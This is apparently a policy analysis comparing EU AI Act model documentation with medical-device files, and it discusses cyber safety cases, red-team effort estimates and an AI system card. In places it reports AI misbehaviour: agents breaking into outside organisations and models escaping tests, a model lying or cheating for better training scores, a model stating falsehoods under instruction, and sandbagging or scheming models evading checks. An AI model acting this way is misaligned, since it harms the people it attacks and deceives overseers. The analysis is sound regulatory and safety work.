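For general-purpose models, *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act replaces the intended purpose with a looser requirement to list the tasks the model is intended to perform and the kinds of AI system that can include it. An entry as vague as "general assistance with text, images and code" would probably be enough. The developer also provides its acceptable use policy, the model's architecture and number of parameters, and details of the training data, computing power and energy consumption.

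Developers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluations, the results and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. But they do not have to say in this document how much harm the results imply, how likely that harm is or why it is acceptable. A developer could report that its model completed 40 per cent of a set of practice cyberattacks without saying whether that was too many. The AI Act separately requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but Annex XI has no heading for the reasoning, a requirements checklist, a benefit-risk analysis or a plan for monitoring after release.

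Companies that build products on somebody else's model receive a shorter document. The EU AI Act's *Annex XII* entitles them to the model's intended tasks, its licence, the maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. It does not mention test results, so the maker of a medical chatbot could receive every item on the list without learning how often the underlying model gets drug doses wrong.

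The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, one of the Code's three chapters, partly fills this gap. Signatories must give these companies any further information needed to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days of a request, though signatories may protect trade secrets. The chapter includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the basic information from both annexes and shows who may receive each item. The AI Office sees the items only if it requests them. It must state its legal basis and purpose, and may request only what is strictly necessary for its work. A notified body, by contrast, routinely receives the whole file for a class III device.

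The completed form would help a reviewer in the same way as product codes and supplier certificates, by showing which model the developer released and what went into it. The reviewer would have to look elsewhere for an account of the risks.

### Who writes a Model Report

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but it is a crude substitute for the MDR's risk classes because a developer with more efficient methods could train an equally capable model with less computing power. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties for models with systemic risk. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission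 to update the threshold.

The chapter, published in July 2025, is voluntary. A developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the AI Act, while other developers have to show compliance in some other way. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this presumption a strong incentive to sign.

Signatories write two main documents. The Framework sets out the company's general rules for managing systemic risk, much as a risk management plan does under ISO 14971. The Model Report applies those rules to one model. Every signatory must look for systemic risks in general and must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Model Report is therefore close to a collection of hazard files, and the developer does not need to predict every use of the model.

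### Risk tiers and the safety margin

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires signatories to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. For each of the four risks, they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also justify their criteria, explain how they will use them to judge each risk and the overall risk, and leave a safety margin.

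Suppose a developer tests its models on practice attacks against a simulated water company. Its Framework starts tier 1 at 20 per cent of attacks completed and tier 2 at 50 per cent, and requires much stronger safeguards from tier 2 upwards. A new model completes 30 per cent. The developer estimates that better tools could add 12 percentage points before the next assessment, and that its testers may have missed another 5. Adding these gives 47 per cent, so the model stays in tier 1. If the model had scored 35 per cent, the total would be 52 per cent, and the developer would have to add the stronger safeguards and repeat the assessment.

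The safety margin must also account for the possibility that attackers will get around safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards, limiting access or withholding the model.

The developer chooses the 50 per cent itself. Device manufacturers also set their own limits, but they must reduce risks further where they can, and for higher-risk products a notified body can reject their reasoning before sale. The Code has no equivalent of either check.

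CSET sees fixing the tiers beforehand as a way to stop a developer relaxing its standards when a release is imminent, but the protection is limited because signatories may update their Framework. They must record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The developer in the example could respond to a score of 35 per cent by moving tier 2 to 60 per cent. It would have to justify the change, but it would not need the AI Office's consent.

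### Describing the model and its intended behaviour

Under Measure 7.1, the developer first describes the model, its training and the versions on sale, including how their safeguards differ. It also describes how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it. For a general chatbot, expected use is a more realistic heading than intended purpose, because the developer can study how people already use its earlier models.

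The developer must also supply a model specification, which describes how the developer wants the model to behave. The specification covers the principles the model should follow, how it should resolve conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse to help with, and the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before a conversation starts.

*Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, argues that the specification should contain every detail that significantly affects systemic risk. For example, if the model should refuse to help make bombs, the developer should say whether it may still give general information about them. The report also interprets the Code as requiring the developer to provide the system prompt for each of its own products.

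A specification this detailed would partly serve as an intended purpose. A tester could ask for help with a bomb in a hundred different ways and count how often the model breaks the stated rule. But this test only measures how well the model follows the rule, so the developer still has to show that the rule keeps people safe.

### Reasons, estimates and evidence

Under Measure 7.2, the developer must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The developer in the example might write that its conclusion would no longer hold if somebody published a tool that raised the model's score by more than 12 points. If such a tool appeared, the developer would have to update the report.

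MDR Annex II has no heading for such conditions but would benefit from one. The maker of the original dose app assumed that pound errors were no more common among new patients than among others. If the maker had written this down as a condition, hospitals would have known what to watch for.

As evidence under Measure 7.3, the developer reports how it identified each risk, how it thinks harm could come about, and how probable and severe that harm would be. It may express the risk as a number or as a score such as "moderate". It then compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out as much of the model's capability as they can. The dose app's file similarly compares the risk before and after the weight check. A score of "moderate" gives a reviewer much less to dispute than an estimate of one in a million, but without good evidence the precise number would only look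 more rigorous.

Developers must provide all test results that matter for understanding the risks, with details of the tasks, the scoring and any comparison with people, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples can help reveal when a low score has a cause unrelated to the model's ability. If faulty software cut off the model in a tenth of its attempts, the score would make the model look less capable, but a reader of the transcripts might notice the fault. Five samples would have a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of those attempts. A reviewer would need 29 samples for a 95 per cent chance, and the AI Office can ask for more than five.

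The developer also describes its safeguards and their limits. For example, the Code warns that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make such behaviour harder to detect later. Measures against theft of the model have their own list, which works much like the device checklist. A signatory that departs from a listed measure, such as multi-factor authentication, must explain how its alternative achieves the same objective. The Code's drafters could write that list in detail because security engineers have long experience with stolen passwords and infected laptops, but they had much less experience to draw on for risks from the model itself.

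### Outside evaluators

Signatories must normally have independent evaluators test the model. Under Measure 7.4, they add any available reports from those evaluators to the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why they chose those evaluators. A signatory may skip independent evaluation if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call of 20 business days, or if the model counts as similar to one already shown to be safe.

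The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It requires evaluators to have relevant expertise and to be neither financially dependent on the developer nor controlled by it. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers a workshop the AI Office held on what this should mean in practice. The evaluator cannot stop a release, whereas a notified body can by refusing a certificate. If the evaluator's report is unfavourable, the developer has to explain whether and how it took the findings into account, and may then release the model if it still considers the risk acceptable.

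Measure 7.5 has no counterpart in the device file. Under it, the developer tells the AI Office about developments that could change risks across the industry, such as a cheaper training method or model reasoning that is harder for people to read. The developer has reason to report these because other developers may soon adopt its methods. A thermometer manufacturer has no similar reason to warn the authorities about its competitors' products.

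### The two formats side by side

The table compares the Model Report with the six headings of the device file.

| MDR Annex II heading | Counterpart in the Model Report | Missing from the Model Report | Missing from the device file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and specification | 7.1: description, versions, expected use, model specification | A purpose narrow enough to test; a risk class | Rules for refusing requests and resolving conflicts between instructions |
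| Labels and instructions | None | Instructions for users, with warnings about residual risks | – |
| Design and manufacture | 7.1: training method and data; 7.3: security | A list of every site and supplier | Plans for developing the model over the next six months |
| Safety and performance requirements | 7.3: listed security measures, with reasons for any departure | A similar checklist for safety, with a standard and a document for each answer | – |
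| Benefit-risk analysis and risk management | 7.2: justification; 7.3: risk estimates, safeguards and their limits | The benefits | Conditions under which the justification would fail; how the developer decided to proceed |
| Verification and validation | 7.3: test results; 7.4: external reports | Clinical data | Random samples from each test |
| No such heading | 7.5: changes in risks across the industry | – | The whole item |

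Some of the missing information exists elsewhere. Companies that build on the model receive the details listed in Annex XII, and signatories must keep a fuller description of the model's architecture and tests for the AI Office. Neither document gives members of the public who use a chatbot directly an equivalent of a device's instructions.

Like the hazard file, the Model Report has no section on benefits. The developer could mention them in its justification, but the Code does not ask it to weigh them against the risks. The developer can release a model whose risk is slightly below a tier even if the benefit is trivial, but a strong benefit does not make a risk slightly above the tier acceptable.

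### Whether Measure 7.2 makes the report a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The Model Report has a place for all four. Measure 7.1 requires a description of the system, the risk tiers set the objectives, Measure 7.2 requires an argument, and Measure 7.3 requires the evidence. The report also covers the conditions under which its justification would fail, which are similar to a safety case's expiry conditions. In content, the Model Report is closer to a safety case than the device file is.

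But signatories may write the argument in any form. The developer in the example could write that its model scored 30 per cent, that this is below tier 2 even with a margin of 17 points, and that the risk is therefore acceptable. A reader would still not know whether the simulated water company resembles a real one, why 17 points is enough, or why a model that completes nearly half the attacks needs only light safeguards. In a safety case, the developer would have to answer each of these questions with a claim and support it. The Code requires signatories to justify their tiers and run realistic tests, so the AI Office would have grounds to object, but it would first have to notice which steps were missing.

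*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) makes the related criticism that even where the Code demands a justification, developers have discretion over what counts as an adequate one. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a task in OpenAI's capability tests, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. That choice is cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but nothing in the system card distinguishes it from a technical detail. Another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for an equally capable model.

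GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds the same problem in tests for biological risk, which are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements. Each developer would state its decision at each point and the principle behind it. This would give the Model Report one of the main strengths of the device checklist without requiring the AI Office to prescribe the answers.

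A safety case also needs a reviewer whom the developer has to convince. Under Measure 7.7, signatories give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they release the model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, supplying only the justification and the information on industry-wide risks in the meantime. The AI Office could therefore have the conclusion of a safety case without most of the evidence for about three weeks while the public is already using the model.

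Measure 7.2 therefore allows a safety case but does not guarantee one. Two amendments would bring it much closer to doing so. One would require providers to break the justification into claims, each with its evidence. The other would set a deadline for the Model Report far enough before release for somebody to read it.

### Signatories and public summaries

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code of Practice, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. CSET noted that Meta had already said it would not sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but it does not have to use a Model Report to do so.

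The Model Report goes to the AI Office, not the public. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. CSET criticises this for limiting outside scrutiny. Device files are confidential too, but manufacturers of implants and class III devices must generally write a public summary of safety and clinical performance, which their notified body checks. No outside body has to check an AI developer's summary before publication.

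### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

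The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

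Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It did not write to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some. A good Model Report would answer the questions about theft and evaluators, so the Office may not have had reports from some developers, or may have found them not detailed enough.

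In October the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public, after both companies' agents had broken into outside organisations during the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article, reports that the AI Office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. The Euronews article, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so a developer can run dangerous tests before it has to submit one. Device law has separate rules for the period before sale, and a manufacturer generally needs permission before trying a high-risk device on patients.

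*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The AI Office has also begun to explain parts of the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the signatories' duty to decide who within the company manages systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist. A similar checklist for Measure 7.2 would help developers and reviewers.

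Some critics want the EU to act faster. Uuk summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell call on the EU to follow up its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams in developers' laboratories.

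Either plan would need more experts. When the Code came out, the chairs who drafted its safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They wanted the Commission to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, by using its own headhunters and paying technical staff unusually high salaries.

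## A safety case template for frontier AI: the cyber inability argument

The Code of Practice requires developers to justify a model's risks but lets them choose the form of the argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out one possible form for cyberattacks. A developer using the template argues that its model could not cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues, who worked at GovAI and what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, chose this "inability argument" because it was the simplest and best understood way to argue that a model is safe. They offered the template as a proof of concept and warned that some of its claims could turn out to be false.

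### From the top claim to a test score

The top claim is that deploying the AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Goemans and colleagues did not put a number on "unacceptable" because they thought nobody in 2024 could reliably connect test results to a numerical limit, and a number would have suggested more rigour than the evidence allowed. They also assumed that whoever set the limit had already considered the model's benefits, so the template, like the Model Report, has no section on benefits.

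The developer first divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques that security experts already know, and novel ones. For conventional attacks, it lists "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little or no knowledge of security, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The analyst wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a water supply. The AI model provides "uplift" if it lets the analyst perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years' experience in the field.

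This definition leaves out scale. If a model let an apprentice attack 500 companies in the time it used to take to attack five, the apprentice's skill level would not change and the developer would record no uplift. Goemans and colleagues listed this gap as a subject for further research.

The developer can start with the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Since the developer cannot test attacks on a working power station, it tests the model on proxy tasks. The template uses "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a practice system, with separate sets for finding flaws and exploiting them. The developer sets the pass mark by measuring how people at each skill level perform. For example, if apprentices solve 40 per cent of the tasks and analysts solve 15 per cent, an analyst who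 reaches 40 per cent with the model's help has received uplift.

Developers can run these tasks in several settings. In a fully automated evaluation, the model works alone and software scores the result. In an automated evaluation with human oversight, a person can give hints or adjust the model's tools, which shows how much help it needs. In a human uplift study, people attempt the tasks while talking to the model. Uplift studies address the risk model's question most directly, but they are expensive, and paid volunteers may be less determined than criminals. The automated settings matter because an attacker could build an agent from the model to do the work.

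A low score supports the top claim only if the test was good, so the developer also has to defend the test. The table gives the main claims about the test's adequacy. Goemans and colleagues call the entries in the last column "defeaters".

| Claim | Suggested support | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are a good guide to real attacks | Expert opinion; experiments with people | The developer picks tasks that its model is bad at |
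| The pass mark separates useful help from useless help | Scores of people at each skill level | A combined score hides a strength in one skill |
| The testers got the most out of the model | Extra training, better tools, many attempts, independent review | Attackers have private data or unpublished methods |
| The model did not underperform on purpose | Training it on correct solutions; checking for sudden jumps in ability | The solutions do not suit the way the model works |

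Without a recognised standard for such tests, the developer has to make all of these claims itself.

A developer cannot test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so it instead provides evidence that it will watch for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if one appears and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the model's parameters for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw the model.

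### Why inability became harder to argue

When the template appeared, developers relied largely on inability arguments, explicit or implicit. Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be able to underperform on purpose. They also noted that no language model had yet led to a novel cyberattack, and described the threat from AI systems acting on their own as speculative.

In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that their next models might cross the companies' thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and by May Anthropic had activated stricter safeguards for a new model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) cites these events and starts from a model that can already give attackers meaningful help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise reserves inability arguments for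 models that lack the dangerous capability and requires explicit safeguards for the rest.

In summer 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations. A developer could hardly claim that a model capable of this is unable to help a data analyst attack a computer system. Inability arguments may still work for smaller models and for other hazards, but they no longer work for the risk of cyberattacks from the most capable models.

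### Turning attackers' effort into a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that protects its model with several safeguards. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters inputs and outputs, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts and pays people who report weaknesses. The developer then argues that, with these safeguards, the model does not raise the risk above a limit set in advance.

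First, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what attackers would need. A red team, a group of people whom the developer pays to get past the safeguards, then tries to obtain useful answers. The developer records how many hours each tester needs for each additional answer, and adds time for the accounts that an attacker would lose to bans. The result is an estimate of effort, which the developer combines with expert estimates of how long attackers would persist:

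Risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time different attackers are willing to spend, so the integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates the risk with the protected model and subtracts the risk if the model did not exist.

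Suppose 100 novices a year attempt an attack. Ninety give up after one month and ten continue for six. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work, so a novice needs six months with the protected model to do what would take three with an unprotected one.

| | Chance of success after one month | Chance of success after six months | Expected successes a year |
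|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19 |
| Model without safeguards | 1% | 10% | 1.90 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.2% | 3% | 0.48 |

The unprotected model adds 1.71 successful attacks a year and the protected one adds 0.29. If each attack causes €10 million of damage, the protected model adds €2.9 million of damage a year. The developer can compare that figure with its limit.

The estimate can go out of date quickly, because many more people look for weaknesses after release than before. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the red team working after release and give the developer one month to correct any problem that would push the risk over the limit. They simulated the sudden appearance of a method for defeating all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a one-month deadline was soon enough, but it would be far too long for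 an attack that takes only a few days.

They acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, and suggest choosing each one so that it overstates the risk. One assumption is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. In practice, an attacker might look up the blocked parts elsewhere. The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000, assuming that the AI model adds to the risk in no other way. That assumption would be hard to defend for cyberattacks, because criminal gangs and governments also carry them out and could use the AI model.

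### One hazard, written twice

A device manufacturer would record a cyber hazard in its risk table. For an invented model, one row, turned on its side, might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model can find and exploit flaws in software |
| Foreseeable misuse | A novice asks for help attacking the computers that control a town's water pumps |
| Harm | Residents lose their water supply for several days |
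| P1, a novice who asks gets useful help | 1 in 50, from the previous model's records: 8 of 400 users last year |
| P2, the help leads to an outage | 1 in 100, an expert estimate |
| Control | A new filter, which let through 1 of 1,000 test requests |
| Risk before the filter | 400 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.08 outages a year |
| Risk after the filter | 400 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.004 outages a year, or one in 250 years |
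| Limit | One outage in 100 years |
| Conclusion | Acceptable |

The row is complete and the arithmetic is correct, but the method suits accidents better than attacks. A nurse who types a weight in pounds corrects the mistake when the app blocks the calculation, whereas an attacker rewrites a request that the filter blocks and tries again. If each new version had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 700 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

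Attackers also learn from one another, so once one posts a prompt that works, the other 399 can copy it. If all 400 got useful help, the expected number of outages would rise from one in 250 years to four a year, even though the developer had changed nothing. The figure of 400 is also doubtful because it comes from a weaker model, and more people may ask for help when they hear that the new one is better at the job.

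The row also doesn't explain why the test result should hold in real use. The filter stopped 999 of the developer's test requests, but attackers may not write similar ones. Perhaps no test request came from someone who claimed to maintain the pumps, or who split the job into 20 harmless-looking questions.

The developer could instead write a short argument. Its top claim is that the model, with its safeguards, will not add more than one outage in 100 years by helping novices. Four smaller claims support it:

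| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests cover the ways a novice would seek help | Water engineers and security testers wrote and reviewed them | A way into the pumps that none of them considered |
| A novice needs at least 300 hours to get past the safeguards | Twenty skilled testers, with a bonus for success, tried for up to 400 hours each, and the fastest took 320 | Somebody publishes a method that works |
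| Very few novices will spend 300 hours on it | Expert estimates based on past attacks | A war or a strike gives many people a motive |
| The developer will block a published method before anyone can use it against the pumps | In drills, staff took four days; experts think the attack would take at least three weeks | Managers hesitate to restrict a popular product |

The second claim concerns the effort an attack takes, not the success rate of a single request, so it already allows for attackers who try again. If somebody publishes a working method, that claim fails and the developer has to rely on the fourth claim. A reviewer can see this dependence and ask whether the drills were realistic, or who can authorize restricting the product outside working hours.

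The argument also has weaknesses. The third claim rests on opinion, and the table does not show how the four claims lead to a figure of one outage in 100 years. To show this, the developer would need a calculation like the one by Clymer and colleagues. A reader can also find the limit and the result faster in the risk table. The developer could keep the row as an index and cite the argument in its last entry.

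### The York critique

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. All three work at the University of York, where researchers have long studied safety cases.

*Safety case template for frontier AI: A cyber inability argument* rejects the suggestion in *Safety Cases* (Clymer and others, 2024) that regulators could eventually turn safety arguments into hard standards. Safety cases belong to a style of regulation in which the authority sets a goal and the company works out how to reach it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to the British nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. The cyber template shows how a fixed rule can fall behind the technology. If a regulator had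 made it compulsory in 2024, developers of the most capable models would now have to defend a claim of inability that is no longer true.

Feakins and colleagues also want a safety case to cover the whole life of a system. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because the engines passed their final tests. An AI developer makes similar decisions when it chooses training data or adopts a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. The cyber template starts with a finished model, so a developer could complete it without mentioning any of these decisions. The criticism applies less to the period after release, for which Goemans and colleagues included monitoring, revision and an emergency plan.

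Their third demand is that the argument rest on a hazard analysis, much like the one device manufacturers carry out under ISO 14971. AI researchers tend to start with a capability and a very large harm, which leads to odd results. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. A hazard log that the developer keeps from the start of the project would also include smaller harms, some of which may be early signs of larger ones.

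One of their criticisms is that the template by Goemans and colleagues supports the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" directly with evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The objection is sound, because a monitoring plan can show that a developer would react to a new attack, but not that there is no risk of one.

The York group's own example is less detailed than the template. It covers a model that hides its real aims and a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, and groups the controls for each by whether they apply during development, at deployment or after release. The evidence comes from existing research, not from tests of a particular model. Feakins and colleagues also favour industry standards for individual hazards, like the safety levels that carmakers use. They would therefore welcome rules that support the argument, and object only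 to rules that replace it.

### How much confidence an argument deserves

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a version of the novel-attack branch that does contain an argument. Its central claim is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five, and the developer shuts the model down within one more.

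Barrett and colleagues gave these claims example probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 per cent, and also assigned probabilities to the four assumptions that connect them to the evidence and to each other. Multiplying all seven numbers gave a confidence of only 20 per cent in the seven-day claim. They then worked backwards from a target of 95 per cent. If all seven parts are equally certain, each needs a probability *p* for which

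*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.993

Each part could therefore have at most a 0.7 per cent chance of being wrong. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, especially for claims that depend on a forecast, such as whether the developer would take the model offline within a day. A full safety case has many more parts, and 95 per cent confidence may not be enough for the gravest harms.

The multiplication assumes that the parts are independent, which they may not be. If one team handles both monitoring and shutdowns, for instance, a staff shortage would affect both. The method also penalises thorough work, because every additional claim lowers the score. A regulator that demanded a minimum score would encourage developers to leave claims out.

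Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely the template's eight defeaters were to hold. They prompted 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to play experts such as economists and policy analysts. Their average estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent for seven of the defeaters, and 19 per cent for the eighth, that a scheming model could get around extra training. The averages barely changed when Barrett and colleagues repeated the exercise, but copies of one model share the same biases, so this consistency is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

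The search for doubts is more useful than the final percentage. Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist for this search, partly to guard against confirmation bias. In one of their examples, a developer notices that it has picked an unusually hard proxy task, which would make its model look less capable, and replaces it with an easier one. They recommend that people outside the company also look for flaws.

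### Standard formats and argument patterns

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues for more standardisation. Companies may mean substantially different things by a "robustness claim", so a regulator cannot easily compare their claims. A standard structure would also help a reviewer notice a missing part. Lee and colleagues add that writing each case from scratch takes too long when models change so quickly and many teams have never written one.

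A standard format should also make reviews faster, though nobody seems to have measured this for AI safety cases. It would reduce the delays that BSI sees when information is missing or hard to find, but reviewers would need as long as before to check whether 20 testers were skilled enough.

For safety cases to be comparable and complete, developers mostly need to answer the same questions. The York group's objection to hard standards is strongest against rules that also prescribe the answers. A regulator could therefore ask every developer how long it takes to get past its safeguards, without setting a required number of hours or a method of measurement.

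An argument pattern is a reusable piece of reasoning with blanks for the details. The four claims about the water pumps would become a pattern if the developer took out the target, the type of attacker, the 300 hours and the four days. Another developer could fill in the blanks for an attack on a hospital's records, or combine the pattern with others in a larger case. Lee and colleagues offer four patterns for problems typical of AI, such as frequent updates and tests with no correct answer. The York researchers also use patterns, and Habli and colleagues build much of their argument from ones developed earlier at the university.

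A regulator could treat patterns much as the EU treats harmonised standards. A developer would normally use the recognised pattern for a hazard, but could use a different argument if it explained why that argument was at least as good. Reviewers would know where to look in most safety cases and could spend the time saved on the unusual ones.

Few good patterns are available. *Safety Cases* rates 16 arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they could provide and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None received full marks on all three. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that safety cases would change companies' behaviour much, especially at the less responsible ones. Such a company could fill in the blanks of a pattern carelessly.

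A bad pattern could also spread a mistake to every developer who uses it. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a new language model does at least as well on safety tests as widely used ones, and the developer concludes that it is safe and acceptable. That conclusion follows only if the widely used models are safe enough. Whoever maintains the patterns would need to publish a list of each one's known weaknesses, add to it after incidents, and withdraw a pattern when models become too capable for it to hold, as has happened with the cyber inability argument.

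## A published system card compared with the device file

Developers rarely present their safety evidence as a formal argument, but they publish a system card with most major models, describing the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, has more than 200 pages. Both names refer to the same model. Fable 5.1 is for general use, with extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted customers.

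Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a companion document published in August, assesses the risk of catastrophic harm across the company's models. In later system cards, the company reports what has changed since.

### The card under the six headings

| Annex II heading | What the card contains | Missing from the card |
|---|---|---|
| Description and specification | The two configurations and their safeguards; which one each test used | A purpose narrow enough to test; a risk class |
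| Labels and instructions | Links to the usage policy and support page | Instructions for users, with warnings about residual risks |
| Design and manufacture | Half a page on training; seven pages on problems in the training data | The number of parameters; a list of datasets and suppliers |
| Safety and performance requirements | Thresholds from the company's own policy | A checklist with a standard and a document for each answer |
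| Benefit-risk analysis and risk management | Risk ratings in words; an update to the Risk Report | A section that weighs benefits against risks |
| Verification and validation | Most of the card, including 49 pages on alignment and 40 on capabilities | An equivalent of clinical data |

In the half page on training, Anthropic names the kinds of data it used and then mostly describes how its web crawler treats website owners.

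*Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. A notified body would probably return a device file with such gaps. But the seven pages on training data include information of a kind device manufacturers rarely publish, such as cases where the model lied or cheated to earn a better score during training.

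The card has no statement of intended purpose, but under the MDR a manufacturer's advertising also counts towards that purpose. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of another model three weeks later, promotes that model for programming and office work and mentions a tester who used it to convert 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. Under device rules, Anthropic would need evidence for such claims in the file, and coding benchmarks like those in its cards would supply some of it. The safety tests, however, mostly concern uses that no company advertises, such as making weapons.

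Some of the card's findings belong in instructions for users. For example, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models. If a company instructs the model to state something false, the model more often complies when it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model, so this matters to a customer who asks an online shop's chatbot about a refund and is unlikely to read a 200-page system card.

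### One requirement and its evidence

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, contains the nearest thing to a list of requirements. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whom someone would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's answer on CB-2 would fit into the device checklist like this:

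| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
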